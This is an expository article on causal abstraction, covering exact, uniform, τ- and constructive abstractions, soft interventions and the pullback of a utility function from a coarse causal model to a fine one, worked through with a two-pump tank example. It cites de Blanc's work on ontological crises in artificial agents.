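# Carrying a utility function from a coarse causal model to a finer one

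## Two causal models, a map between them, and a utility on the coarse one

A causal model describes mathematically how a system behaves on its own and how it would behave if someone intervened on it. Most systems can be described by several such models, at different levels of detail. For example, a physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by the motion of every molecule, or by its temperature and pressure alone. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of affairs, with higher numbers for states that an agent likes better. It has to be defined over the variables of some model, and people usually choose a simple one, because they care about having a warm room or a full tank and not about individual molecules.

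Suppose a more detailed model then becomes available. The utility function u has no values for its states. If a function τ (tau) maps each detailed state to the simple state it amounts to, the obvious remedy is to give each detailed state the utility of that simple state. This new utility function is the composition u∘τ. Its reliability depends on how well τ preserves causal relationships. This is the subject of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model (the coarse model) faithfully summarises a detailed one (the fine model).

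### Structural causal models and interventions

The standard formalism is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its exogenous variables, often called noise, stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained and have a probability distribution. Every other variable has a structural equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Drawing the noise once and solving the equations gives one state of the system, which is a value for every variable that has an equation. The noise distribution therefore determines a probability distribution over states.

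The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A causal model with fixed parameters therefore defines a family of distributions, one for each intervention. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, add that a modeller should state which interventions the model covers. They imagine two light bulbs in a room with a window, where one can remove either bulb but cannot reach the switch or cover the window. Their model includes only do(bulb 1 off), do(bulb 2 off), and the two together.

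A system of the same kind, made up for illustration and with numbers that come from no published work, has two pumps and a tank. Pump A and pump B are each off (0) or on (1), and the tank ends up full (L = 1) or not (L = 0). Left alone, each pump behaves like a fair coin, independently of the other. The fine model has three equations:

A = E₁

B = E₂

L = 1 if E₃ ≤ 0.1 + 0.4(A + B), and 0 otherwise

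E₁ and E₂ are the coin tosses, and E₃ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The tank therefore fills with probability 0.1 if no pump runs, 0.5 if one runs and 0.9 if both do. The three variables each take two values, so there are eight states.

The model distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Finding the tank full raises the probability that pump A was running from 0.5 to 0.7, but filling the tank from a hose, which is do(L = 1), leaves it at 0.5.

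The coarse model keeps L and replaces the two pumps with one variable F, the number of pumps running. Without intervention, F is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and L = 1 if E₃ ≤ 0.1 + 0.4F. This model has six states and no variable for which pump is on.

### Mapping states and mapping interventions

The abstraction map τ sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one. For the pumps it adds up the first two entries and keeps the third:

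τ(a, b, l) = (a + b, l)

The fibre of a coarse state is the set of fine states that map to it. The fibre of "one pump running, tank full" has two members, because the running pump can be A or B. Each of the four coarse states in which F is 0 or 2 has only one fine state in its fibre.

A map between interventions is needed as well as a map between states, because causal models also differ in what one can do to them. The intervention map ω (omega) sends interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one. It sends do(A = a, B = b), which sets both pumps, to do(F = a + b). It sends setting the tank to setting the tank, and doing nothing to doing nothing. Both do(A = 1, B = 0) and do(A = 0, B = 1) go to do(F = 1), so each is a realisation of do(F = 1), meaning one way to carry it out.

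Suppose an intervention switches on pump A and leaves B to its coin toss. Under do(A = 1), F is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Setting F to a constant can't produce this distribution, and neither can leaving the system alone, since F is then sometimes 0. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a rule for deciding whether a fine intervention has a coarse image. The rule maps every fine state compatible with the intervention to its coarse state. If the resulting set is exactly the set of coarse states that remain when certain coarse variables are fixed and the rest vary freely, then fixing those variables is the image of the intervention. If no coarse intervention matches in this way, ω is undefined there. For do(A = 1), the mapped set contains the states with F equal to 1 or 2. Since this set includes more than one value of F but not all of them, do(A = 1) has no image.

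The admissible interventions are those for which the abstraction is claimed to hold: doing nothing, setting both pumps, setting the tank, or setting all three. The list matters as much as the map. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that the exact transformations they prove would stop being exact with a larger set of interventions.

The list also depends on a choice of which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, begin with a dialogue in which one researcher asks another to set a quantity to 5, and accepts his action as the right intervention only once the data match her prediction. They prove that if we use the model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions qualify, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. The pumps are simple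 enough that we can avoid this problem by specifying beforehand, for instance, that flipping A's switch while B's power is cut counts as do(A = 1, B = 0).

### The commuting square

We can get from a fine intervention to a distribution over coarse states in two ways. We can carry out the intervention in the fine model and map the results up with τ, or map the intervention up with ω and carry it out in the coarse model. An abstraction is exact if both routes give the same distribution for every admissible intervention. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the square commutes when the distributions match.

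To write this as a formula, let P(· | do(i)) be the fine model's distribution under intervention i, and Q(· | do(j)) the coarse model's distribution under intervention j. Applying τ to a distribution means giving each coarse state the total probability of its fibre, an operation known as the pushforward. The condition is then

τ(P(· | do(i))) = Q(· | do(ω(i))) for every admissible i.

If i is do(A = 1, B = 0), the state in the fine model is (1, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 0), each with probability 0.5. These states map to (F = 1, L = 1) and (F = 1, L = 0) in the coarse model. ω maps the intervention to do(F = 1), and the coarse model fills the tank with probability 0.5 when F is 1, so the two distributions are identical. The other realisation of do(F = 1), do(A = 0, B = 1), gives the same result. With no intervention, the tank is full half the time in both models.

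It works because the fine equation for L contains A and B only through their sum. Adding up variables is safe only under conditions like that. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which researchers long treated as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can increase the total equally but change the disease rate in opposite directions, so trials of the effect of "raising cholesterol" gave conflicting results. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the general argument that if two fine interventions have the same image but produce different responses in the fine model, no coarse model can match both. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, a 2025 paper on the same square, calls the mismatch between the two routes abstraction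 error.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve order. If one fine intervention extends another, by fixing the same variables to the same values and also fixing others, its image must extend the other's image. In the pump system, setting both pumps and the tank extends setting only the pumps, and do(F = 1, L = 1) extends do(F = 1) in the same way. Without this requirement, the distributions can match while the models conflict. In one of their examples, an operator can set one variable in the fine model and then set a second while keeping the first fixed, but the images of these two steps are "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", so the second would undo the first.

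### The utility and its composition with the map

In standard expected utility theory, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if it assigned a number to each outcome and ranked gambles by their probability-weighted average. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change any choice. In this theory, the numbers only describe the agent's preferences. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) disputes this, arguing that causal assumptions should often guide judgments about how the value of one variable depends on another. The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic of the pumps, but it matters for what should happen to a utility when the causal model under it changes.

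Let the coarse utility be u = 10L − 3F, so that a full tank is worth 10 and each running pump costs 3. The expected utility of an intervention is the sum, over states, of probability times utility:

do(F = 0): 10 × 0.1 − 0 = 1

do(F = 1): 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2

do(F = 2): 10 × 0.9 − 6 = 3

An agent with this utility runs both pumps.

Here u is a function of the variables, not a node in the causal graph. Many diagrams of decision problems draw utility as a node with arrows running into it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) argues against this using an example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting many and the other few. Their utility nodes would be logically related with no causal mechanism between them, which violates the assumption that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent. Treating u as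 a function is also convenient here because a function of coarse states composes directly with τ, whereas a node would have its own equation, which an intervention could overwrite.

The composition, or pulled-back utility, is

(u∘τ)(a, b, l) = u(a + b, l) = 10l − 3(a + b).

| Coarse state (F, L) | Its fibre, as (A, B, L) | Utility of every state in the fibre |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
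| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 10 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | −3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 7 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

By construction, u∘τ is constant on each fibre, so it cannot represent a preference for pump A over pump B. Under do(A = 1, B = 0), its expected value in the fine model is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the same as that of u in the coarse model under do(F = 1). It also has an expected value under fine interventions that have no coarse counterpart. Under do(A = 1) with B left to chance, the tank fills with probability 0.7 and 1.5 pumps run on average, so the expected utility is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. This calculation uses τ and the fine model, but not ω.

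### Where the question comes from

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc proposed composing a utility function with a map between models. He calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and he worries about an artificial agent that improves its ontology after its programmers have written its goal in terms of the old one. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should evaluate anything. Defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs would avoid this problem, because those inputs do not change when the ontology does. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build agents care about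 the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for it.

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states, and looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. Like τ, φ runs from the model now in use back to the model over which the goal was written. Unlike τ, it is stochastic. It sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states, so the utility of a new state is an average of old utilities. He also assumes that the agent's possible actions are the same in both ontologies, so he needs no intervention map. To choose φ, he pairs it with a second map running the other way, and asks that translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back come as close as possible to predicting the result directly. This is essentially the square above, except that it has to hold only approximately. De Blanc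 calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. His one worked example is a corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent believed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) later treated ontological crises as part of a wider problem, in which agents need several models of the world at different levels and these models do not line up perfectly.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this form of the square in 2017. They were interested in prediction, and asked when a scientist who models temperature and pressure, or total cholesterol, can claim to describe the same system as someone who models the parts. Their answer was the exact transformation, which requires the condition in the formula above, that ω preserve order, and that every coarse intervention have at least one realisation. The definition does not involve utilities. Beckers and Halpern found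 it too permissive and proposed a series of stricter ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), with the network as the fine model and a simple algorithm that researchers think it carries out as the coarse one.

Work combining utilities with causal abstraction is recent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond use the square to ask when a group of agents counts as a single agent with its own utility. One of their cases is a learning system made of an actor, whose objective is a high rating from a critic, and the critic, whose objective is to predict reward accurately. Neither part has reward as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarse model with one agent maximising reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. They find a utility on the coarse model, whereas de Blanc's problem is to carry a given utility from the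 coarse model to the fine one.

Three questions arise for any pair of models. The first is whether the new utility is well defined. The map τ has to be defined for every fine state that can occur, and if u∘τ is to guide choices made with the coarse model, the expected utility of a coarse intervention should not depend on which fine realisation is used. The second is whether two different maps both make the square commute for the same two models. Each map has its own u∘τ, and different actions might be best under each. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. The third is whether any map is exact, and often none will be. If pump B were weaker than pump A, a tank fed by B alone would fill less often than one fed by A alone, and "run one pump" would no longer have a single probability of success or a single expected utility.

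## Choosing a definition of valid abstraction and testing the map

Whether a map is valid depends on the definition used. Beckers and Halpern arrange five definitions in order of strictness. All five require the two routes round the square to agree, but they differ in which interventions and probabilities the agreement must cover and in how freely a modeller may choose ω. Where the routes disagree, the coarse model may predict the wrong expected value for u∘τ, so anyone carrying over a utility should know what each definition leaves unchecked.

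### Exact and uniform transformations

The exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues is the weakest of the five. It compares two models with fixed noise distributions, over whatever list of interventions the modeller has chosen. Beckers and Halpern show that any two unrelated causal models can satisfy it if the noise in each takes a single value with certainty, so that each model always ends up in one particular state, and if doing nothing is the only admissible intervention. When τ sends every state of one model to the state in which the other always ends up, the square commutes, and the same construction works in the opposite direction. A traffic light could be an abstraction of the pumps in this sense, and vice versa. If u were a utility over traffic lights, u∘τ would give every state of the pumps the same number, and an agent using it would be indifferent between all its actions.

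Probabilities can also coincide when the list of interventions is long. In an invented variant of the pump system, pump A alone fills the tank exactly when the river is high, and pump B alone exactly when it is low. The river is high on half the days, and nothing else changes. Each pump alone still fills the tank with probability 0.5, so τ is still exact. In a wet year, with the river high on 80% of days, pump A alone would fill the tank with probability 0.8 and pump B alone with probability 0.2. "One pump running" would then no longer have a single value, even though every equation is unchanged.

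A uniform transformation doesn't depend on the probabilities in this way. For every distribution of the fine noise, there must be some distribution of the coarse noise that makes the transformation exact. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition without any probabilities. Call one complete setting of the noise variables a context. Write M(e, i) for the state that the fine model reaches in context e under intervention i, and N(e′, j) for the state that the coarse model reaches in context e′ under j. There must be a function σ from fine contexts to coarse contexts such that

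τ(M(e, i)) = N(σ(e), ω(i)) for every context e and every admissible i.

The original pumps meet this condition if σ adds the two coin tosses and keeps E₃, but the river variant doesn't. When the river is high, do(A = 1, B = 0) fills the tank and do(A = 0, B = 1) leaves it empty, but both map to do(F = 1), and one coarse context can't produce both results. This failure matters for a utility if the probabilities might shift after the coarse model is built, or if the agent can learn about the noise before it acts. An agent that looked at the river first could pick the right pump every day, but an agent using only the coarse model would have no reason to look.

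Beckers and Halpern also say that their pair of unrelated models fails the uniform test, but the pair passes under the definition as they wrote it. This is because a constant τ gives the same coarse state whatever the fine noise is, and some coarse context produces that state. Their next definition adds the requirement that excludes constant maps.

### Letting the state map fix the intervention map

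A uniform transformation still allows the modeller to choose ω separately from τ. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, two models have the same two binary variables. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and in the second, the two are independent. The admissible interventions set X₁ alone in the first model, and set both variables to the same value in the second. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω map "set X₁ to 1" to "set both to 1". Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether X₁ affects X₂. Suppose the utility is 1 when X₂ = 1. An agent using the first model would set X₁ to 1 and expect a utility of 1, but if the second model is correct, setting X₁ has no effect on X₂.

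In another example, the coarse model is more detailed than the fine one because it contains all the fine variables plus a switch. Its equations match the fine model's when the switch is on and are arbitrary when it is off. The map τ sends each fine state to the coarse state with the same variable values and the switch on. A utility u on the coarse model could therefore assign any values to the states with the switch off without changing u∘τ.

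The definition of τ-abstraction rules out both examples. It requires τ to reach every coarse state, which excludes the unused switch and the constant map. It also derives ω from τ, by the rule that left do(A = 1) without an image. If τ is the identity, this rule sends "set X₁" to "set X₁", and the modeller can't replace that with "set both". The coarse model's interventions must be exactly the images of the fine ones. So every coarse state with a utility is the image of at least one fine state, and the modeller can't fix a bad map by relabelling the actions.

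In the pump system, each of the three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 27 interventions. Under the rule, 15 of them have an image, and these are the admissible interventions already listed. Each of the other 12 sets one pump and leaves the other to its coin toss.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction may still cover as few interventions as the modeller likes. A strong abstraction covers every fine intervention that the rule maps to a coarse one, and every coarse intervention must be the image of at least one fine intervention.

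Sensible maps can fail this. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its speed, height and mass, and map these to its kinetic and potential energy. An object of any given mass can have any kinetic and potential energy, depending on its speed and height, so the rule maps "set the mass to m" to "do nothing". But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. If an agent with a utility over energy relied on the coarse model, it would wrongly conclude that changing the mass makes no difference. The map does give a τ-abstraction if the list of interventions contains only doing nothing and setting all three variables together.

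The same problem appears in a smaller example of theirs, restated here with rooms. Each of two rooms is bright if its own lamp is on or if a skylight they share is open, and the coarse model records only which rooms are bright. The map sends shutting the skylight to "do nothing". Suppose each lamp is off with probability one half and the skylight is shut with probability one half, all independently. Then both rooms are dark one time in eight when nobody intervenes, and one time in four when someone shuts the skylight.

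A strong abstraction may also be impossible because the coarse variables constrain each other. In another example, the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 by 100 grid. The halves overlap in a quarter of the grid, so the two counts never differ by more than 2,500. Even if a utility has a separate term for each count, an agent can't set one count without limiting the values the other can take. Beckers and Halpern point out that a single variable counting the black pixels across both halves does give a strong abstraction.

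A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which τ computes each coarse variable from its own cluster of fine variables. The clusters don't overlap, and any fine variables left over drop out of the coarse model. The pumps meet this definition, with A and B in the cluster for F, and L in a cluster alone. If u is a sum of one term per coarse variable, as 10L − 3F is, then u∘τ is a sum of one term per cluster, so it is clear which part of the fine system each term is about. Beckers and Halpern expect most practical cases to be constructive, and they conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is.

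### Matching what people observe but not what they do

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example with a two-dose cancer drug. Patients from wealthy backgrounds usually take both doses, and the drug helps only those patients. The coarse model drops wealth and keeps only whether the patient took both doses and whether they recovered. Of the patients who take both doses by choice, 85.3% recover. If doctors made everyone take both, 50% would recover. The researchers in the example build a coarse model in which treatment is an independent coin toss and treated patients recover with probability 0.853. This model matches every probability observable without intervening.

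So this model is an exact transformation if doing nothing is the only admissible intervention, but not if giving both doses is also admissible. Suppose recovery adds 10 to utility and treatment subtracts 5 (both numbers are invented). Untreated patients recover with probability 0.1 in both models, so no treatment has an expected utility of 1. Treatment has an expected utility of about 3.5 in the coarse model and 0 in the fine model. An agent using the coarse model would therefore treat, even though treatment is worse than no treatment in the fine model.

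Switching to τ-abstraction would not help, even with the doses on the list. The uniform transformation and the stricter definitions compare equations, and require only that some distribution of the coarse noise fits. In the drug example one does fit, with the noise behind treatment correlated with the noise behind recovery. The researchers' equations work, but their probabilities are wrong. Anyone who needs expected utilities therefore also has to check the coarse model's own probabilities, whichever definition they choose.

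Xia and Bareinboim sort a causal model's distributions into three layers: observations, interventions, and counterfactuals. They show that a coarse model which matches the fine one on a lower layer will almost never match it on a higher one. The expected utility of an action belongs to the interventional layer. In the river variant of the pump example, the two models agree on interventions but disagree on counterfactuals. When pump A alone has filled the tank, the fine model implies that pump B alone would have left it empty. The coarse model represents both choices as "one pump", so it implies that the tank would have filled either way. This disagreement doesn't affect a utility over outcomes, but it would matter to an agent that cared whether its choice of pump had made the difference.

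### Soft interventions

The 12 interventions without an image include an ordinary action, switching on pump A and leaving B alone. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to cover actions like this. A hard intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable to a fixed value. A soft intervention replaces the variable's equation with a new function, whose value may still vary but can depend only on what the old one depended on.

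We can write the coarse equation for F as F = E₁ + E₂, the sum of the two coin tosses. Under do(A = 1) the equation becomes F = 1 + E₂, a soft intervention that makes F equal to 1 or 2 with equal chance. The tank then fills with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 in the coarse model, the same as in the fine one. With soft interventions, all 27 fine interventions have an image, and we can compute the value of running A alone from the coarse model without using the fine one.

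Massidda and colleagues give a similar example, in which the fine model adds two one-bit numbers and stores the answer as two bits, while the coarse model stores it as one integer. Setting the last bit to 1 changes the integer's equation from Y₁ + Y₂ to 2Y₁Y₂ + 1, so the integer can still be either 1 or 3 and isn't set to a constant.

The pumps only work this way if the coarse model keeps the two tosses as separate noise variables. Suppose its only noise variable is their total. The contexts "A's toss is 1, B's is 0" and "A's toss is 0, B's is 1" then become one coarse context. After do(A = 1), one pump runs in the first context and two run in the second, so the total doesn't determine how many pumps run. Giving F a fresh coin toss can still make the probabilities match, but the context-by-context condition fails.

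Soft interventions can also make ω ambiguous. Two coarse functions may agree on every state the noise produces but differ on others, and then both qualify as the image of the same fine intervention. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the two models' equations to agree on all states, including those the noise never produces. The image is then unique, and their formula for it applies the altered fine equations to any fine state in the fibre and maps the result up.

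### Running the test

The test itself is the same for all these definitions, and only the list and the standard of agreement change.

1. List the admissible interventions. Include doing nothing and every action the agent might take.
2. Use τ to find the image of each one. If an intervention has no hard image, find a soft one or take it off the list, and record that the coarse model has no value for it.
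3. Compute the fine model's distribution under each intervention, and add up the probabilities within each fibre.
4. Compute the coarse model's distribution under the image, using the coarse model's own noise.
5. Compare the two over all the coarse states, and not just for the variable of interest. Exactness requires them to be equal, though a user may be able to live with a small error if they can bound its cost. To test for a uniform transformation or anything stricter, compare the states context by context as well.

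With no intervention, the fine pump model gives A = 1, B = 0, L = 1 a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and A = 0, B = 1, L = 1 the same probability. These two states form the fibre of (F = 1, L = 1), so the fibre has probability 0.25. The coarse model also gives (F = 1, L = 1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The models agree on the other five coarse states too. For example, both give (F = 0, L = 1) a probability of 0.025 and (F = 2, L = 1) a probability of 0.225. Setting the tank doesn't change the pump probabilities in either model, and setting all three variables makes the outcome certain.

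The test rejects a map that uses a cruder variable G in place of F, where G is 1 if any pump is running and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, the tank is full in 63.3% of the cases where G = 1, so the new coarse model fills the tank with that probability when G = 1 and with probability 0.1 when G = 0.

| Fine intervention | Chance of a full tank, fine model | Coarse model with F | Coarse model with G |
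|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| do(A = 1, B = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.633 |
| do(A = 0, B = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.633 |
| do(A = 1, B = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.633 |

The model with G would be exact if the list contained only doing nothing, switching both pumps off, and setting the tank. It is no longer exact once the list includes switching a pump on.

With n binary variables there are 3ⁿ hard interventions, so it is often easier to check the equations. Xia and Bareinboim give a condition for this called abstract invariance. It requires that, for any two fine states in the same fibre and any context, applying each cluster's equations to both states gives results that map to the same coarse value. They prove that a coarse model matching the fine one on all three layers exists exactly when the fine model, or another with the same counterfactual distributions,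 meets this condition. For the pumps with F, the condition holds because only L has causes among the other variables, and its equation depends on A and B only through their sum. With G, it fails because one pump running and two pumps running are in the same fibre, but when E₃ is 0.7 the tank stays empty with one and fills with two.

The condition can also help in finding a better map. Total cholesterol fails it, but the difference LDL − HDL passes in Xia and Bareinboim's simplified model, where LDL and HDL are each high or low. It passes because it distinguishes high LDL with low HDL from low LDL with high HDL. When the condition holds, their algorithm builds the coarse model by keeping the fine noise and applying the fine equations to any member of each fibre. For the pumps this produces F = E₁ + E₂, the version that soft interventions need. For the cancer drug it produces a model that gives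 the correct answer of 0.5.

### What the categorical account changes

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat an abstraction as a relation between the questions one can ask of the two models, such as "what is the distribution of the outputs if we set these variables?". Most presentations, including Beckers and Halpern's, map interventions upwards from the fine model to the coarse one. Lorenz and Tull argue that mapping them downwards is more natural for constructive abstraction, so that "set F" corresponds to "set A and B". One equation then covers all the values of F at once. These changes only reformulate the definitions, but some of their other definitions would change whether a map counts as valid.

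Their version of the exact transformation is looser than the original. It requires ω to reach every coarse intervention but not to preserve order, so a map would no longer fail merely because the image of a second step undoes the first. It also allows fine interventions of any kind. For example, an engineer could wire the pumps so that B runs exactly when A doesn't. One pump would then always be running, and the tank would fill half the time, just as under do(F = 1). Beckers and Halpern only consider setting variables to constants, so for them this isn't an intervention. It isn't a soft intervention in Massidda and colleagues' sense either, because it makes B depend on A. Under the looser definition, it can count as another realisation of do(F = 1).

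Lorenz and Tull also define interchange abstraction, which is weaker than constructive abstraction and comes from work on neural networks. It requires checking only interventions that set a cluster to values the fine model produces by itself on some input, because those may be the only ones anyone can check in practice. This restriction makes no difference for the pumps, since the coin tosses produce all four combinations. But if a safety interlock normally stopped both pumps from running together, the test would not include do(A = 1, B = 1). An agent with the utility 10L − 3F prefers that action, and if it could override the interlock, it would be relying on an untested part of the coarse model.

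Their strictest definition, mechanism-level abstraction, is new. Each equation of the coarse model must correspond to a particular piece of the fine model, and the two models must agree piece by piece as well as in their final distributions. The pump example meets this standard, because the equations for A and B together give the equation for F, and the fine equation for L gives the coarse one. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real abstractions will meet it. The stricter standard does not affect the expected utilities of the actions already on the list, which depend only on the distributions. But if someone later replaced part of the fine system, such as the tank, the correspondence would make clear which coarse equation had to change.

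## Pulling the utility back and checking that it is well defined

Once a map τ passes the test, composing it with the utility u is easy, but whether the result is well defined depends on which of three things people mean by that phrase. The first is that u∘τ gives a number to every fine state that can occur, which requires only that τ be defined on all those states. The second is that the expected value of u∘τ under a fine intervention equals the expected utility that the coarse model gives to the image of that intervention. An exact abstraction guarantees this. The third is that u∘τ ranks fine actions in the same order as the coarse model ranks their images, which is what anyone choosing between actions needs. This follows from the equality of expected values.

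### A number for every state

The number u(τ(s)) is defined whenever τ is defined at the fine state s and u is defined at the coarse state τ(s). This condition does not involve cause and effect. For example, the cruder map that records only whether any pump is running (G) is not exact, but the utility 10L − 3G still pulls back along it to all eight fine states.

τ may not cover every state of the fine model if its author had fewer states in mind. Suppose an engineer adds a third setting, "jammed", in which a pump's motor runs but moves no water. The rule "add up the running pumps" doesn't settle whether a jammed pump counts. It should count if the cost of 3 stands for electricity, but not if that cost stands for water drawn from the river. Until someone decides, u∘τ has no value in those states. Counting a jammed pump as running also stops the square from commuting, because the coarse model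 would then predict that the pump helps fill the tank.

States that never occur can't affect any expected value, so τ need not be defined on them. With the safety interlock, for example, states with both pumps on have probability zero, so their utility under u∘τ doesn't matter unless the agent can override the interlock.

If a model has infinitely many states, the expected utility may be infinite even when every state has a finite utility. Suppose a tank holds 2 litres with probability 1/2, 4 litres with probability 1/4, 8 litres with probability 1/8 and so on, and utility is the number of litres. Each state adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The pump models have finitely many states, so this can't happen there.

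### Equal expected values

If the abstraction is exact, then for every admissible intervention i

E[u∘τ | do(i)] = E[u | do(ω(i))],

where the left side is an expected value in the fine model and the right side is one in the coarse model. The proof applies the standard change-of-variables rule of probability theory to the square. It is worked out here and comes from no published paper on abstraction. Writing s for fine states and t for coarse states,

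E[u∘τ | do(i)] = Σₛ P(s | do(i)) × u(τ(s))

= Σₜ u(t) × (total probability of the fibre of t under do(i))

= Σₜ u(t) × Q(t | do(ω(i)))

= E[u | do(ω(i))].

All the fine states in the fibre of t have the same utility, u(t), so we can combine their terms. The pushforward gives t the total probability of the fibre, which equals Q(t | do(ω(i))) by exactness. Only this last step uses exactness, and it needs only the equality of distributions in Beckers and Halpern's statement of the exact transformation, not the requirements that ω preserve order and reach every coarse intervention.

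With no intervention, the six states of the coarse model contribute 0, 0.25, −0.75, 1.75, −0.15 and 0.9 to the expected utility, for a total of 2. In the fine model, the −0.75 is the sum of two contributions of −0.375, one from a state with pump A running and one from a state with pump B running. The 1.75 is likewise the sum of contributions of 0.875 from two states, and the total is again 2.

| Fine intervention | Its image | Expected u∘τ, fine model | Expected u, coarse model |
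|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | do(F = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| do(A = 1, B = 0) | do(F = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 1) | do(F = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| do(A = 1, B = 1) | do(F = 2) | 3 | 3 |
| do(L = 0) | do(L = 0) | −3 | −3 |
| do(L = 1) | do(L = 1) | 7 | 7 |

By the same argument, each possible utility value has the same probability in both models, so the worst case, the spread, and the chance of a loss are the same too, not just the average. Doing nothing and running exactly one pump both have an expected utility of 2, but the utility is negative 27.5% of the time with no pumps running and 50% of the time with one. An agent that particularly disliked losses could learn this difference from either model.

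The proof also covers maps like de Blanc's, which send each fine state to a probability distribution over coarse states. For these maps, we divide each fine state's probability among coarse states according to that distribution before summing, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Conversely, if the two expected values agree for every utility on the coarse states, the abstraction is exact. In particular, they then agree for the utility that is 1 in one coarse state and 0 in all the others, whose expected value is the probability of that state, so every coarse state has the same probability by both routes. Agreement for a single utility shows much less. The expected value of 10L − 3F depends only on the probability of a full tank and the average number of pumps running. A coarse model in which the tank is full half the time however many pumps run would match the fine model's value of 2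 for doing nothing, but would give −1 for running both pumps, where the fine model gives 3.

The equality is also a special case of a published bound. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study a learner that repeatedly picks one of several interventions on a causal model and receives a random reward, which is one of the model's variables. They prove that the expected reward of a fine action differs from that of its image by at most the sum of the consistency error and the reward discrepancy. The consistency error is the distance between the distributions at the ends of the two routes round the square. The reward discrepancy is the distance between the reward's distribution before and after the map relabels it. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) restate the result for a pair of maps τ and ω in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making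 in complex bandit problems*. If we treat the value of u as the reward, the reward discrepancy is zero, because pulling u back gives each fine state the same number as its coarse state. The consistency error is also zero when the abstraction is exact, so the bound is zero.

### The same ranking

Each admissible intervention has the same expected utility in both models, so for any admissible interventions i and j, u∘τ ranks i above j in the fine model exactly when u ranks ω(i) above ω(j) in the coarse model. The differences in expected utility are also the same. For example, running both pumps has an expected utility 1 higher than running one in either model. Averages of these values match too, so both models give the same expected utility when an agent tosses a coin to choose between admissible actions.

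An agent can therefore find the best fine action by finding the best coarse action and carrying out any realisation of it. This works only if the coarse actions it compares are images of fine actions it can perform. In the coarse pump model, do(F = 0, L = 1) has the highest expected utility, 10. This action means switching off both pumps and filling the tank from a hose. An operator without a hose has to exclude this action before concluding that both pumps should run.

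Zennaro and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. Even when the abstraction is exact, the best action in the fine model may not map to the best action in the coarse model. One of their constructions swaps labels. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a treatment T and an outcome Y are each 0 or 1, Y equals T 90% of the time, the coarse model has the same equations, and the map exchanges 0 and 1 in both variables. The square commutes. But if each model's reward is its own outcome variable, the best fine action is do(T = 1), and its image, do(T = 0), is the worst coarse action. Their other construction keeps the order of the outcomes but changes their rewards. Suppose one action always gives a middling outcome, and another gives the best outcome 40% of the time and the worst otherwise. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first action has the higher expected reward,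 1 compared with 0.8. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the second does, 4 compared with 1.

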